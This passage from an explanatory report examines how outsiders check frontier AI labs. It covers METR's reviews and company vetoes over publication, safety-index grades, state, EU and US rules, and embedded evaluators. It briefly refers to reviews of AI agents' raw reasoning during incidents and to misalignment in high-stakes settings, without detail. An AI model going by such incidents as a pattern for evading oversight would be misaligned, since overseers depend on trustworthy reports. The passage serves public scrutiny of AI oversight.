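The first eight weeks would have ended in early November if METR had started on the day of the announcement. METR's list of its updates included no review of the incidents by 23 November, but this is weak evidence that METR hadn't finished, because the list also omits its August report on OpenAI. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research was a separate project. So the better terms have not yet produced a public finding to compare with the one from OpenAI.

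### Who can block publication?

An outsider who learns that a lab broke its own rules may be unable to tell anyone. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need OpenAI's approval before they disclose results from pre-release testing. METR's published reviews give examples of such restrictions.

METR secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the rest.

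Anthropic had even more power over an October review of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after its feedback. They call the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

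A veto matters even if the company doesn't use it, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed and can't tell how many it blocked. In May, METR published a critical review of an earlier risk report, which is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism.

The November review was harsher in one respect. METR compared Anthropic's public August report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have established this from the public report alone. Anthropic made heavy redactions but did not stop METR from publishing the criticism.

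During the OpenAI investigation, METR knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It says this pressure affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. To partly compensate, METR publishes a statement with each review about whether the company removed anything important, so readers can tell when something is missing, though not what it was.

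Money is less of a problem in METR's case, because it runs on donations and doesn't take payment from labs for its assessments. By August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it accepts free use of the models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000 over its six days at OpenAI. This is less worrying than a fee, because METR can't pay salaries with it, but it lets the company control how fast the investigators can work.

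Labs also have a legitimate reason to limit what they share with outsiders. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Every organisation that holds a lab's secrets is another target for thieves. That is a good reason to have investigators work on the lab's premises and to redact technical details, but a much weaker reason to let the lab decide which questions investigators may ask.

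### Grades from outside

Most outsiders have no access and have to judge labs by what they publish. The Future of Life Institute does this twice a year. For its Summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded the companies in each area against an absolute standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

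| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |

Risk assessment is the graded area that most directly covers the checks. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, trials with human participants, outside testing, independent review and bug bounties. Its grades are based on what companies did rather than what they promised. All three companies got the same letter grade, but OpenAI led because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers.

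Small differences between overall grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If all seven experts graded every area and the areas counted equally, OpenAI's score would be an average of 42 grades, and raising three or four of them by one step would have made it a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The gap between these three companies and the rest is much clearer, since no other company scored above a D+.

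A second assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covered only safety frameworks. It scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These percentages are so low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers calculated a fairer benchmark by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of these would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the benchmark was 75% and the median 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on whether they involve internal auditors. This is harder to excuse than a weak test for sabotage, because appointing an auditor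 doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

Grading a company's documents can reveal a missing role, a vague threshold or a promise dropped since the last version. It can also show that a commitment is feasible, because another company has already made it. But Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does, and that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

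When Stelling and colleagues ranked Anthropic first, contractors had been using its models without biological-weapons filters for months. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Anthropic first, on evidence it collected before the company disclosed the gap in August. Neither group could have learned of the gap from the public documents. The frameworks have also changed since then. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 34% describes a document the company no longer uses.

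### What the law requires, and from when

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026. Besides imposing duties on internal use, it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework. Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a large lab, but a public finding that the lab had violated its framework might.

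It is also unclear what would count as a violation, because many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor can show that a lab missed a 30-minute deadline, but can hardly show that it failed to consider something it said it "may" consider. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate. The law also doesn't require an independent audit.

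In the EU, duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The regulator can then judge the company against those criteria as well as the promises it chose to make.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois goes further on verification and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

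A yearly audit would suit some checks much better than others. Anthropic's filter gap lasted about 11 months, so an audit on a random day each year would have had roughly an 11 in 12 chance of falling within it, though the auditors would still have had to test the contractors' route to the models to find the gap. But Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, and an annual audit could easily take place after staff had stopped using all of them. Outsiders would need to check decisions about particular models sooner than that.

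### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies could act on it well before the Illinois audits begin. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, which fits KSL's description of the Trump administration as encouraging AI companies to police themselves. If a company chooses its own auditor and can keep the findings private, the public may learn only that an audit took place.

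Anthropic has separately promised to let external evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch staff make decisions, instead of reviewing a report on those decisions months later, as METR did in November. At OpenAI, an embedded evaluator might have heard about the message board in May and asked in July why the cyber evaluations were restarting.

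By late autumn, the promise had led only to an announcement of terms. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote on 20 October that Anthropic had engaged them before it published *An update on independent evaluators*, that they had not had the level of access described there, and that they expected different terms in future. In his 5 November post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also described METR's work on the pace of research as separate from the embedded evaluators. He argued that reviewers with more access get a clearer picture and can more easily draw attention to problems. METR's list of updates to 23 November includes no report from an embedded evaluator.

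More access alone won't be enough. Someone who works beside a lab's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and may hesitate to report a problem if the lab can end the arrangement. An evaluator would be in a much stronger position than METR was in any of its 2026 reviews if they could report a broken rule to a regulator without the lab's permission, and the lab could not dismiss them for it.
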